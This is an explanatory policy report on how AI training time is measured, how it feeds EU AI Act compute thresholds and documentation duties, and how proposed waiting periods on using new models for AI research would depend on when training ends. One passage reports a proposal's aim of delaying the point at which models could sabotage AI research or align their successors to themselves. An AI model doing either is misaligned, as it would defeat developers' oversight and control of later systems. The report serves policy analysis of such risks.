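# Standards for measuring AI training time, and whether government agencies should set them

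## What training time means and why a regulator would need to define it

Training time is the length of time a developer spends training an AI model. A single training run can have several defensible lengths, which can differ by weeks. For a long time this hardly mattered outside engineering teams, but some rules for AI developers, in force or proposed, now depend on how long a model trained or on the day its training started or stopped. Few people argue for a training-time standard for its own sake. The question mostly comes up in debates about how to count the computation that goes into a model and about time-based rules.

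### How developers train a large model

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in a fixed design. Training sets those numbers. A computer runs a batch of text through the model, measures the error in the model's predictions, works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. It repeats this process batch by batch, through trillions of words.

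A large AI model can't practically be trained on a single chip. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps records of AI models, estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. One Nvidia H100, the chip Meta used, would need about 3,000 years to do that at a realistic speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, reports that Meta ran 16,384 H100s at once. The chips split the work and keep exchanging results, so one broken chip can hold up thousands of others.

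Breakages are one reason developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state from which training can resume. After a crash, the developer loses only the work done since the last checkpoint. Checkpoints also allow planned stops. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, describe halting a run, saving its state and resuming on different hardware. Such pauses make it hard to count the days a run took, because it can stop for a month and then continue from where it left off.

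Training also comes in stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text. Post-training then prepares it for use through fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which reinforces the model's attempts that score well. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% as much computation as pretraining. A year later, Erben and colleagues cited a figure of about 20% of total computation for post-training in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. They also warned that the idea of a discrete "training run" was becoming ambiguous as developers kept updating their models. A developer who stops counting when pretraining ends will report a shorter training time than one who counts until release, even for the same model.

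### Four measures of one run

Suppose a developer starts a training run on 1,000 chips on the morning of 1 March and finishes on the evening of 30 March. The elapsed time, which engineers also call wall-clock time, is 30 days, including any pauses.

For five of those days, the data centre has no power and no training job runs anywhere. Active time excludes such periods, so it is 25 days. Start-up, failures and work that the developer later discards take up another three days. The remaining 22 days are productive time, which is the time spent on computation the developer kept.

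Accelerator-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours each was in use. Here that is 1,000 chips × 25 days × 24 hours a day, or 600,000. This figure is the closest to what a cloud provider would bill, but readers can't work out how long the run lasted from it unless they also know the number of chips.

All of these are reasonable answers to "how long did training take?" Epoch AI's guide to its database of models uses elapsed time, so ten chips running for one hour count as one hour. It adds up every stage of training but leaves out the time spent on any previously published model that the developer built on. The guide gives no rule for pauses. The database has a training time for only 558 of its 3,731 models.

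### From time to computation

Time matters to regulators largely because it is one of the four ingredients of training compute, the total number of operations used in training:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that training achieves. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models. Utilisation is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. The European Commission (2025) uses the same formula in its guidelines on the AI Act, the EU's main AI law.

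Training a model for 100 days on 1,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation takes about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using 2,000 of the same chips for 50 days at the same utilisation gives the same total. In practice, doubling the chips doesn't quite halve the time, because coordinating more of them lowers utilisation. The length of a run alone therefore doesn't measure the scale of a model. In an extreme case from Epoch AI's records, xAI's Grok 3 trained for 90 days and used about 92 times as much compute as Falcon-180B, a 2023 model from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute that trained for 180 days.

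The utilisation and time in the formula have to cover the same period. If the developer in the March example measures utilisation only while the chips are running but multiplies it by all 30 days, the result is 20% too high.

### What a regulator could do with the figure

Disclosure is the simplest use, and it is already law in the EU, where providers of general-purpose models have to document training time.

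A regulator could also use training time to check the compute figure a company declares. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose systemic risk, once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. Companies estimate this figure themselves. Erben and colleagues recommend that they also send the Commission the training duration, the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation and the model's basic architecture. Suppose a company declares 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the earlier 1,000-chip run. If the run lasted 100 days, the implied utilisation is 40%, which is ordinary. If it lasted only 50 days, the implied utilisation is 80%, well outside the usual range, and something in the declaration is probably wrong.

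The same study suggests a cross-check that doesn't involve time. For most language models, compute is roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of text units (tokens) used in training. If the two estimates diverge, the regulator knows what to ask about. The law only partly provides for this use. The threshold is binding, but the European Commission lets providers choose their own estimation method if they document their assumptions. The experts recommend that providers also submit the duration for verification, but this is not required.

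Legal deadlines could also depend on when training ends, but so far these are only proposals, such as a waiting period before a new model may help build its successors. The existing deadline in Article 52 of the AI Act depends on compute instead. A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the compute threshold, or after it becomes known that it will. Erben and colleagues think a developer would typically know this one to three weeks before the final pretraining begins.

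The remaining possibility is a cap on the length of runs. No law in force sets one, and the idea doesn't seem to have a serious sponsor. It's easy to see why, since a developer facing a 60-day limit could buy more chips and do the same training in 60 days. A cap might even hinder oversight. *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that inspectors who visit data centres from time to time could miss a fast run, while a slow one gives researchers more hours to monitor the model as it trains.

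### How long frontier runs last

Training a frontier model has taken about three months in the cases where a figure has been published. Epoch AI lists 95 days for GPT-4, 100 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Llama 3.1 405B and 90 for Grok 3. The latest entry in that list dates from July 2025, so it doesn't cover the models that lead the field now. In a separate analysis of 38 large language models, Epoch AI found that frontier training time had grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020.

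Training time probably can't keep growing like that for long, for an economic reason that Sevilla and colleagues worked out in 2022. A developer who must finish a model by a fixed date can start early and give the chips more time to run, or start later and get better chips for the same money. If hardware performance per dollar improves at a continuous yearly rate g, a run of length L that starts at time S delivers compute per dollar proportional to e^(gS) × L. Delaying the start slightly raises the speed in proportion to g and cuts the remaining time in proportion to 1/L, so the two effects balance when L = 1/g. A developer who trains for longer than that will get less compute for the same money than a rival who started later.

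Better algorithms and bigger budgets reward waiting in the same way, so their growth rates go into the sum too:

longest sensible run = 1 ÷ (growth of hardware value + growth of algorithmic efficiency + growth of spending)

Each rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives yearly multiples of 1.49 for hardware (chip performance per dollar) and 3.5 for spending (training costs). Epoch AI uses a yearly multiple of 3 for algorithms. The rates add up to ln 1.49 + ln 3 + ln 3.5, or about 2.75, and dividing one year by 2.75 gives 4.4 months.

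| Growth counted | Yearly multiples | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware only (2022 rates) | 1.32 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms (2022 rates) | 1.32, 1.72 | 1.2 years |
| Hardware, algorithms and spending (2022 rates) | 1.32, 1.72, 2.8 | 6.5 months |
| Hardware and algorithms (Epoch AI's later update) | 1.35, 3 | 8.6 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and spending (November 2026 rates) | 1.49, 3, 3.5 | 4.4 months |

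Whether spending belongs in the sum is debatable. Epoch AI now leaves it out, reasoning that a developer can add newly bought chips mid-run and so gains little by waiting for a bigger budget. That gives a limit of 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2, which frontier runs would reach around 2027 on the current trend. But leaving spending out seems to make the limit a little too long. In May 2026, Epoch added a case to the 2022 article where the developer can add chips during a run but must keep its original algorithms. Using the November 2026 rates in that equation gives a limit of about six months.

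The rate of algorithmic progress is the least certain input. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates roughly 3 times a year, based on the falling price of using models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates 60 times a year, but it measures only how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. Using 60 instead of 3 lowers the three-part bound to about two months, which would make every frontier run listed above too long. Either developers face a different rate when they plan a run, or they don't plan this way.

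There is some evidence that developers don't time their runs to catch the best hardware. *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run* examined 95 past runs and found that the average one used chips about two and a half years out of date. Researchers who replied to its author said hardware and software progress were too hard to predict to plan around. Hardware does improve in jumps. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar was nearly flat from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year. The upper bounds on training time still mostly held, as the longest run in the essay's data lasted six months and exceeded only the strictest bound. In a later comment on the essay, a member of Epoch's staff conceded that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the downside of delaying release, but still expected a limit of about a year to be roughly binding.

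A regulator needs only a rough upper limit on how long training runs last. A cap of a year or more would restrict almost no developers, and a yearly report would often arrive after the run it describes had ended. The argument also applies specifically to elapsed time, because rivals' hardware and methods keep improving while a run is paused. A month's delay therefore sets the developer back a month, whether or not any chips were running.

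### What a common definition would add

Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that no standardised method existed for measuring training compute, and Erben and colleagues repeated the point a year later. Heim and Koessler thought the exact details of the method weren't critical, because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year.

A rough measure of training time seems adequate for a compute threshold. An error of 20 days in a 100-day run changes the compute estimate by 20%, and the European Commission accepts estimates within 30%. A rough measure works poorly for rules that set time limits. If a company has to wait 60 days after training ends, a 20-day disagreement about the end date is a third of the waiting period. Two companies with identical runs could then face different obligations because only one counted post-training, which would favor the company with the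 more convenient definition.

Published training times have a similar problem on a smaller scale. If one developer reports 90 days including pauses and another reports 60 days excluding them, a reader can't tell which training run was longer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) argues that transparency requirements for industry should rest on clear standards developed by policymakers, and that companies' claims should be independently verifiable.

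The measures differ most in how they can be verified. An inspector can check elapsed time with two dates, once a rule specifies which events they mark. Checking active time requires logs from the system that schedules jobs on the chips. Productive time is harder to check because it depends on the developer's own account of which work it kept. Erben and colleagues note that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, and they suggest that regulators accept totals and averages, including total running time, instead of a log for every chip.

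## The EU duty to document training time

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest existing duty to record training time. Its *Annex XI* requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation that covers "the computational resources used to train the model" as well as "training time, and other relevant details related to the training". The Act doesn't define training time. A voluntary form includes an entry for it, and non-binding guidelines explain how to count compute. The Commission has the power to write binding measurement rules but doesn't appear to have used it.

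### Who must record it and who can see it

A provider is a company or other body that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) usually treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. This threshold is a hundredth of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk, so the duty covers many developers far from the frontier, though Annex XI lets the level of detail vary with "the size and risk profile of the model".

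Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence don't need this documentation if they meet certain conditions, unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 2(8) of the Act also excludes research and development before a model reaches the market. The Act can still apply to some unreleased models, and Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house exempts it.

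A company that fine-tunes another developer's model, and so becomes the provider of the new version, has to document only its own changes. The training time it documents could be two days even if the original model trained for three months.

Training times stay mostly out of public view. A working group under Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani wrote the transparency chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which providers can sign to help show that they comply. Under the code, a provider gives its training time to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, only on request. National authorities have to go through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and can cover only what the authority strictly needs. Officials must keep the answers confidential. Companies that build products on the model don't get the training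 time, and the code only encourages providers to consider publishing their documentation. The AI Office is therefore the only body that can collect exact training times from all developers, and it can compare them only if the developers measured the same thing.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. As Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), it can now fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission to give the provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings.

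It would be harder to prove that a provider's figure is wrong than that the provider refused to give one, because the Act doesn't settle what the provider should have measured.

### The form's entry for training time

The code's *Model Documentation Form* has an entry for training time. For the AI Office, the provider must give "a description of what period is being measured" and the duration "in wall clock days" and "in hardware days". Each number must have "at least one significant figure". The form's examples are 9 × 10¹ wall-clock days, and 4 × 10⁵ Nvidia A100 days plus 2 × 10⁵ Nvidia H100 days. For national authorities, the provider describes the period the same way but picks only a range for the duration: "less than 1 month, 1—3 months, 3—6 months, more than 6 months".

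Wall-clock days are elapsed time, at least in the usual engineering sense. Hardware days are accelerator-hours divided by 24.

One significant figure is very coarse. A provider could enter 1 × 10² days for a run of either 96 or 149 days. Hardware days are just as coarse, and they matter more because a regulator would multiply them by chip speed and utilisation to check a compute figure.

In the form's own example, 4 × 10⁵ A100 days and 2 × 10⁵ H100 days come to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming 40% utilisation and the peak speeds that the Commission uses for these chips in its guidelines. But the unrounded numbers could be from 3.5 to 4.5 × 10⁵ A100 days and from 1.5 to 2.5 × 10⁵ H100 days, which puts the total between 0.9 and 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Rounding alone could therefore hide whether the model is above the threshold. Providers must report compute itself to two significant figures, so the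 AI Office would be checking a fairly precise number against a rough one.

The ranges for national authorities have a different weakness, because frontier runs cluster around one of the boundaries, three months. Three calendar months last between 89 and 92 days, and the runs of Llama 3.1 405B, Grok 3 and GPT-4 all took between 89 and 95. For runs of that length, a one-week pause could change which range the provider ticks.

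### What the entry leaves open

The description of the period is the most useful part of the entry. If a provider says that its figure covers the first to the last step of pretraining, excluding a nine-day outage, an official at least knows what the number means. But the provider chooses the period, so two honest providers can choose different ones.

The most obvious gap is that the form has no instruction on whether to count pauses in training. "Wall clock" suggests that they count, because the term normally means all the time that passes between start and finish. Hardware days are also ambiguous, because a provider could count every day for which it had reserved the chips or only the days on which they were running the job.

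The form also leaves unclear whether training time includes failed attempts. Suppose a developer trains for 20 days, finds a fault in the data, discards the result and starts again, finishing 80 days later. The developer could report either 100 days, counted from the first start, or 80 days, counted from the second.

Later fine-tuning probably causes the largest differences. In its guidelines, the Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pretraining run, and counts all later work by the same provider as part of that model, even after release. Providers who sign the code also agree to update their documentation when something relevant changes. Suppose a developer pretrains a model for 90 days from 1 January, releases it in June and then gives it 20 days of reinforcement learning that end on 20 November. The updated training time could be 90 days (pretraining only),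 110 days (both periods of training) or 324 days (start to finish). The code requires providers to keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market, so the AI Office could at least see how the figure had changed.

### The power to set a common method

The Commission could close these gaps with a delegated act, a binding rule that it adopts under a power in an existing law. Article 53(5) lets it "detail measurement and calculation methodologies" so that providers' documentation is "comparable and verifiable".

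This power covers training time. The article applies to Annex XI, and in particular to "points 2 (d) and (e)". These points are in the first of the annex's two sections, since point 2 of the second section has no lettered parts. Point (d) lists "training time" alongside compute, and point (e) covers energy consumption.

For compute, energy and inference (running the finished model), the form requires providers to describe their own measurement method "in the absence of a delegated act". The training-time entry has no such requirement, which suggests that no rule on time was expected. A provider must describe the period, but not whether its hardware days come from job logs or from an invoice.

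The Commission doesn't appear to have used the power by December 2026. In February, Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission document had de-prioritised the method for estimating energy consumption. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) added that it was uncertain whether this ruled out adoption during the year. Neither report mentions training time. Still, if the Commission has put off the energy half of Article 53(5), it seems unlikely to have hurried the half that includes time, which has attracted much less attention.

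The Commission does not have to act soon. Under Article 97, the power lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects. Either body can also revoke the power at any time, and the Commission must consult experts from the member states before it adopts anything.

### How time feeds the compute threshold

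Training time matters more legally as a factor in training compute. Once the compute used to train a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, its provider normally has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

The annex to the Commission's guidelines sets out both compute formulas introduced earlier, the hardware-based one, which uses chips and time, and the one that uses parameters and tokens. The hardware-based formula defines time as the "total duration of use", in seconds, and utilisation as the average over that duration. If the number of chips changes, the provider calculates compute separately for each period and adds the results. If the chips differ in type, the provider uses a weighted average of their peak speeds.

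"Duration of use" suggests active time, since chips idle during an outage aren't in use. But the Commission doesn't say this explicitly, and when the number of chips changes during a run, it wants the separate periods to add up to the "total duration of training". A provider could satisfy both phrases by treating an outage as a period with zero chips, which adds days to the total but no compute.

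The calculation doesn't require elapsed time. In one of its examples, the Commission took 370,000 H100-hours from the public documentation of a language model with about a billion parameters. It assumed a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, and arrived at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The result would be the same whether the developer used 1,000 chips for about 15 days or 500 chips for a month.

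For the 10²⁵ threshold, providers must count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data (training examples written by a model). If a developer generates 100 such examples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The total excludes evaluations, safety tests, experiments that only informed staff, and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

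The Commission gives no rule for counting training steps that a developer loses in a crash and then repeats. The chips do that work twice, but only the repeated steps shape the final model. A count based on chip-hours will normally include the work both times, while a count based on parameters and tokens includes it once.

The Commission's 30% tolerance for estimates is wide enough that a model above the threshold can be reported as below it. A provider could report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the true total was 1.04 × 10²⁵ and still be within the tolerance.

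### How idle days can push a model over the threshold

Suppose a developer trains a model on 3,000 H100s. The run takes 100 days from start to end, but a power failure stops all work for ten of them. While the chips are running, they reach 40% of the peak speed that the Commission uses for an H100. Each running day then adds

3,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.03 × 10²³ FLOP

At that rate, the model would pass 10²⁵ FLOP during the 98th day of computation. The chips ran for only 90 days, so the actual total is below that. The developer's estimate could still exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, depending on how the developer treats the outage.

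| Treatment of the ten idle days | Time | Utilisation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 90 days | 40% | 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Counted, with utilisation measured only while running | 100 days | 40% | 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Counted, with utilisation averaged over all 100 days | 100 days | 36% | 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The estimate of 1.03 × 10²⁵ mismatches time and utilisation in the same way as the March example. A developer making this mistake would notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic-risk models by accident. The opposite mistake, multiplying 90 days by 36%, makes the estimate 10% too low. A model with a true total of 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then appear below the threshold.

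The 30% tolerance doesn't solve this problem, because the wrong estimate is only 11% above the right one. The Commission could accept either as accurate enough, yet only one triggers new duties.

This problem should be rare, since it requires a model within about a tenth of the threshold or a much longer outage. It could affect developers one step behind the frontier, but not the largest ones, because a model like Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is over the threshold however anyone counts the days.

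### When the two-week deadline starts

A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, and in the Commission's view that period usually starts before training. Developers plan large runs and reserve chips for them in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the large pretraining run begins. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the two weeks start then. If it's below, the provider has to keep tracking its actual and expected compute, and the two weeks start once it knows that the total has crossed the threshold or will cross it.

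The first estimate therefore uses a forecast of training time. If a developer booked a data centre for 100 days and expected to lose ten of them to breakdowns, it would have to leave those ten days out of the estimate or lower its expected utilisation to match.

The notification must include the compute estimate, to two significant figures, and explain how the provider reached it. The Commission's list of required information doesn't include the training duration. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can itself designate the model as posing systemic risk and fine the provider. The extra duties apply as soon as the model meets the threshold, and a provider who argues that its model poses no systemic risk still has to fulfil them while the Commission decides.

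It's less clear when the counting stops. Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act, describes cumulative compute as covering activities "prior to deployment". But the Commission wants providers to keep monitoring compute throughout the model's lifecycle, including updates after release. A developer that keeps training a released model with reinforcement learning might cross the threshold months after the date it gave as the end of training.

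The Commission can also designate a model that hasn't reached 10²⁵ FLOP. One of the criteria in Annex XIII is the amount of compute, which the Commission can infer from a combination of other variables, including cost, energy and the "estimated time required for the training". Combining them makes sense, because time alone doesn't show how many chips were running.

### What the Commission's outside experts advised

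The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) commissioned a collection of six studies on general-purpose models, including one on compute by Erben and colleagues. The experts who contributed to the collection also gave input on the Commission's guidelines, though their conclusions are their own. Erben and colleagues tried to determine when a developer can really know how much compute a model will take, and identified six possible points.

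| Moment | Timing | Knowledge of total compute |
|---|---|---|
| Planning of infrastructure | 3–12 months before training | Very uncertain |
| Design of the model | 1–3 months before | Still quite uncertain |
| Small-scale test runs | 2–6 weeks before | More reliable |
| Commitment of chips to pretraining | Days to 2 weeks before | High confidence |
| Start of training | Day 0 | Direct measurement possible |
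| End of training | Typically 2–6 months later | Certain |

Erben and colleagues prefer the moment when the developer commits its chips, because the estimate is good by then and the developer hasn't yet used most of the compute. They aren't consistent about when that happens, putting it days to two weeks before training in their table, one to three weeks before in their summary, and three to four weeks before in their recommendation for a first notice. They admit that companies reveal little about their planning, so all of these are informed guesses.

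At that point, they would have the provider submit the expected rate of hardware failures and the shortest and longest durations it is planning for. Asking for both durations seems better than asking for one. In the example above, the regulator would have seen immediately that the threshold lay within a range of 90 to 100 days.

The study also suggests two later reports, one when training is complete and another when the model is final. Both depend on an agreed end date, which the study doesn't supply. For models that developers update continuously, it proposes that the duty to notify begin when a developer commits to a training programme that the developer expects to pass the threshold within a set period.

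Erben and colleagues are stricter than the Commission on measurement and would require every provider to submit both a hardware-based and a parameter-based estimate. Across 23 models with both estimates, the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The study's main text recommends taking their geometric mean, but its annex recommends the harmonic mean. With estimates of 1.19 × 10²⁵ and 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which are a factor of 1.4 apart, the geometric mean is just above the threshold and the harmonic mean just below it. Few models would fall in such a narrow gap, but the example shows how detailed a written method has to be.

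They also disagree with the Commission about some of what to count. For instance, they would leave out the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, though they acknowledge that recital 111 lists synthetic data among the things to count. They would also let providers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the total. A developer could then ignore post-training when it takes 1% of the compute, but not when it takes 20%, as in DeepSeek-R1.

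The proposed checks would catch large lies better than small errors. A gap of more than tenfold between a provider's two estimates would count as evidence of a breach, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. The test would not detect ten idle days in a hundred, and it would also miss a careful fraud, since the provider supplies all the inputs.

Cloud companies have better evidence, because their billing and performance records show how many chips a customer had and for how long. That gives the regulator an upper limit on the compute. Data on activity inside the cluster could narrow the estimate, and would probably show when the chips were idle. But around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and it's unclear whether the Act gives the Commission any right to the records. A developer could also split its training between several cloud companies, or might belong to the same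 company as its cloud provider. Energy use is easier to get, because Annex XI already requires model providers to document it. The Commission could use it to estimate hardware hours independently.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP so that regulators can concentrate on the most advanced models. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission hadn't committed to any change by April 2026. A higher threshold would still leave borderline cases, but they would be larger models.

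Erben and colleagues see a need for a standard method, but they warn that any fixed definition of compute gives developers a reason to design training so that less of the compute counts, and they expect the rules to need frequent revision. Their model guidance has the same gap as the Act. Its hardware formula uses "training hours", defined only as the "total duration of the training process". A developer whose run lasted 100 days, including 90 days of computation, could enter either number.

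A consensus standard from a body such as ISO could partly serve the same purpose as a definition in a delegated act, because the AI Office may consider whether a provider follows relevant technical standards when it assesses compliance.

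## Waiting periods that start when training ends

The EU asks developers how long training took. Several American proposals from 2026 depend instead on the date training finished, because they would stop a developer from using a new model to build better ones until a set time after that date. None is law. The only version a company has adopted so far seems to be a 14-day wait at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

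### The proposals and their purposes

AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones, a process usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says he wants American law to limit how fast this happens. He opposes a full pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but thinks the industry has to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely.

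Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei's passage on the speed limit, which describes RSI as a spectrum. At one end, models write code for filtering data or make chips do their arithmetic more efficiently, as they have for years. At the other end, a model builds its successor with no human intervening or understanding the process, and the successor does the same. Amodei calls this "full RSI" and thinks no company should do it. He proposes the waiting period to draw a line between the two ends. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company couldn't use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could later make the period much longer. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quote his comparison of the wait to "a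 control rod", which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Anthropic has committed to a shorter wait of the same kind. For 14 days "after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", the company won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable (reproduced in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

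In August, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and proposes policy, had suggested a much longer wait. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies do AI research only with models that "finished training at least X months earlier, perhaps 9 months". The rule is meant to lengthen takeoff, the period in which AI speeds up its own development, and to postpone the point at which models can sabotage AI research or align the next model to themselves instead of to people. It is one of four options, alongside a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety work, and a ceiling on risk that outside assessors would judge. The group had spent less than a week on the proposals and called them tentative.

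A California bill, SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, has a similar rule. State Senator Josh Becker presented it on 7 December, and White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, reports that the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calls the bill's waiting period a "deployment lag". For a set time after a frontier model's weights "were last changed", the largest developers could train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers and use it for safety and security, but they couldn't use it internally to automate frontier AI research or use its output to materially improve how they design and train frontier models. The group supports the bill but isn't neutral, because it advised one of the bill's sponsors.

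| Proposal | Length of the wait | Start of the wait | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | By implication, the end of training | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities |
| Anthropic's own wait | 14 days | "After training" | Models that advance the frontier |
| AI Futures Project, August | Perhaps nine months | When the model "finished training" | Any model used for AI research |
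| SB 27 | Not yet set | When the weights "were last changed" | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP |

SB 27 is the only one of the four that ties the wait to a specific technical event.

### Five possible end dates

Suppose a developer finishes pretraining a model on 1 March and moves on to reinforcement learning. On 1 April, its staff start testing a checkpoint for safety. Reinforcement learning ends on 20 April, and a last round of safety fine-tuning ends on 10 May. After a week of final tests, managers freeze the model on 17 May, forbidding further changes to it.

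| Event that starts the clock | Date | 14-day wait ends | 60-day wait ends | Nine-month wait ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 1 March | 15 March | 30 April | 1 December |
| First internal use | 1 April | 15 April | 31 May | 1 January |
| End of reinforcement learning | 20 April | 4 May | 19 June | 20 January |
| Last change to the weights | 10 May | 24 May | 9 July | 10 February |
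| Freezing of the final version | 17 May | 31 May | 16 July | 17 February |

If the waiting period starts when pretraining ends, the 14-day wait ends on 15 March, eight weeks before the model is complete. Even the 60-day wait ends ten days before the last fine-tune. The developer could use the finished model to develop its successor the day it was ready without breaking the rule.

The end of pretraining and the last change to the weights are 70 days apart. That gap is longer than the 60-day wait and five times as long as Anthropic's, but only about a quarter of a nine-month wait. Short waits therefore need a much more exact definition of when training ends than long ones do.

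If the waiting period begins at first internal use, a developer could start it early by running one trivial test. First use is also hard to define. Developers commonly run automatic tests on checkpoints throughout training, so a strict reading might put first use in the opening days of pretraining.

Starting the waiting period at the end of reinforcement learning probably fits Amodei's purpose best. He wants to limit how quickly new capabilities feed into the next model, and a short safety fine-tune at the end usually adds few capabilities. But somebody would have to decide which stage of training was the last to make the model more capable. The developer knows most about this and has the strongest reason to choose an early date. It could call a late stage "safety fine-tuning" even if that stage also made the model better at programming.

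The last change to the weights is easier to check. An auditor can compute a hash of the saved model, a short string of characters that would almost certainly be different if even one weight changed. If a hash computed on 9 July matches one from 10 May, the developer has not changed that copy for 60 days.

Under this definition, though, a safety fix restarts the wait. Suppose that on 4 July, five days before the wait ends, staff discover that the model will help with cyberattacks, and they retrain it overnight to refuse. The corrected version has new weights, so its 60 days run from 5 July to 3 September. The developer still has the uncorrected copy, whose wait ends on 9 July. For the next eight weeks, the rule would allow the developer to do AI research with the flawed version but not with the repaired one. An exemption for safety fixes would solve that, but it would bring back the argument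 about which changes count as safety work.

Managers decide when to freeze a model, and a developer gains nothing by delaying the freeze because that also delays the end of the waiting period. But managers might declare a model frozen and then let engineers keep adjusting it. A regulator could require both a declared freeze and a matching hash to show that the model hasn't changed since.

These definitions also need a rule for the time before the waiting period starts. Read literally, a ban that covers only the days after training lets the developer use a checkpoint for research while training continues, which presumably nobody intends. SB 27 could avoid the problem if each checkpoint counts as a model, because a checkpoint saved this morning has weights that changed this morning.

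### Models that keep changing

Some developers keep updating their models after release, which makes it hard to define a final version. If a developer changes the weights every week and the law treats all the versions as one model, a 60-day wait that restarts with each change never ends. If the wait runs only from the first version, later versions can be released without a new wait, however much stronger they are. The European Commission treats later work by the same provider as part of the same model when it counts compute, but these problems mean a regulator couldn't simply use that approach for a waiting period.

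Giving each version its own waiting period works better. On 1 July, the developer in the weekly example could do research with any version it had finished by 2 May. A week later, it could use a slightly newer one. The newest model it may use for research would always be older than its newest model by the same amount of time. The developer would have to keep dated copies of old versions.

The start date is harder to set for models derived from older ones. Suppose a developer takes a model that finished training ten months ago and spends an afternoon teaching it to format tables. If every change restarts the waiting period, the developer must wait nine months to use the new version, even though it is hardly more capable than the old one, which the developer is already allowed to use. A more worrying case is a developer who gives the same old model months of reinforcement learning. If the waiting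 period starts at the end of pretraining, the resulting model counts as old no matter how capable it is.

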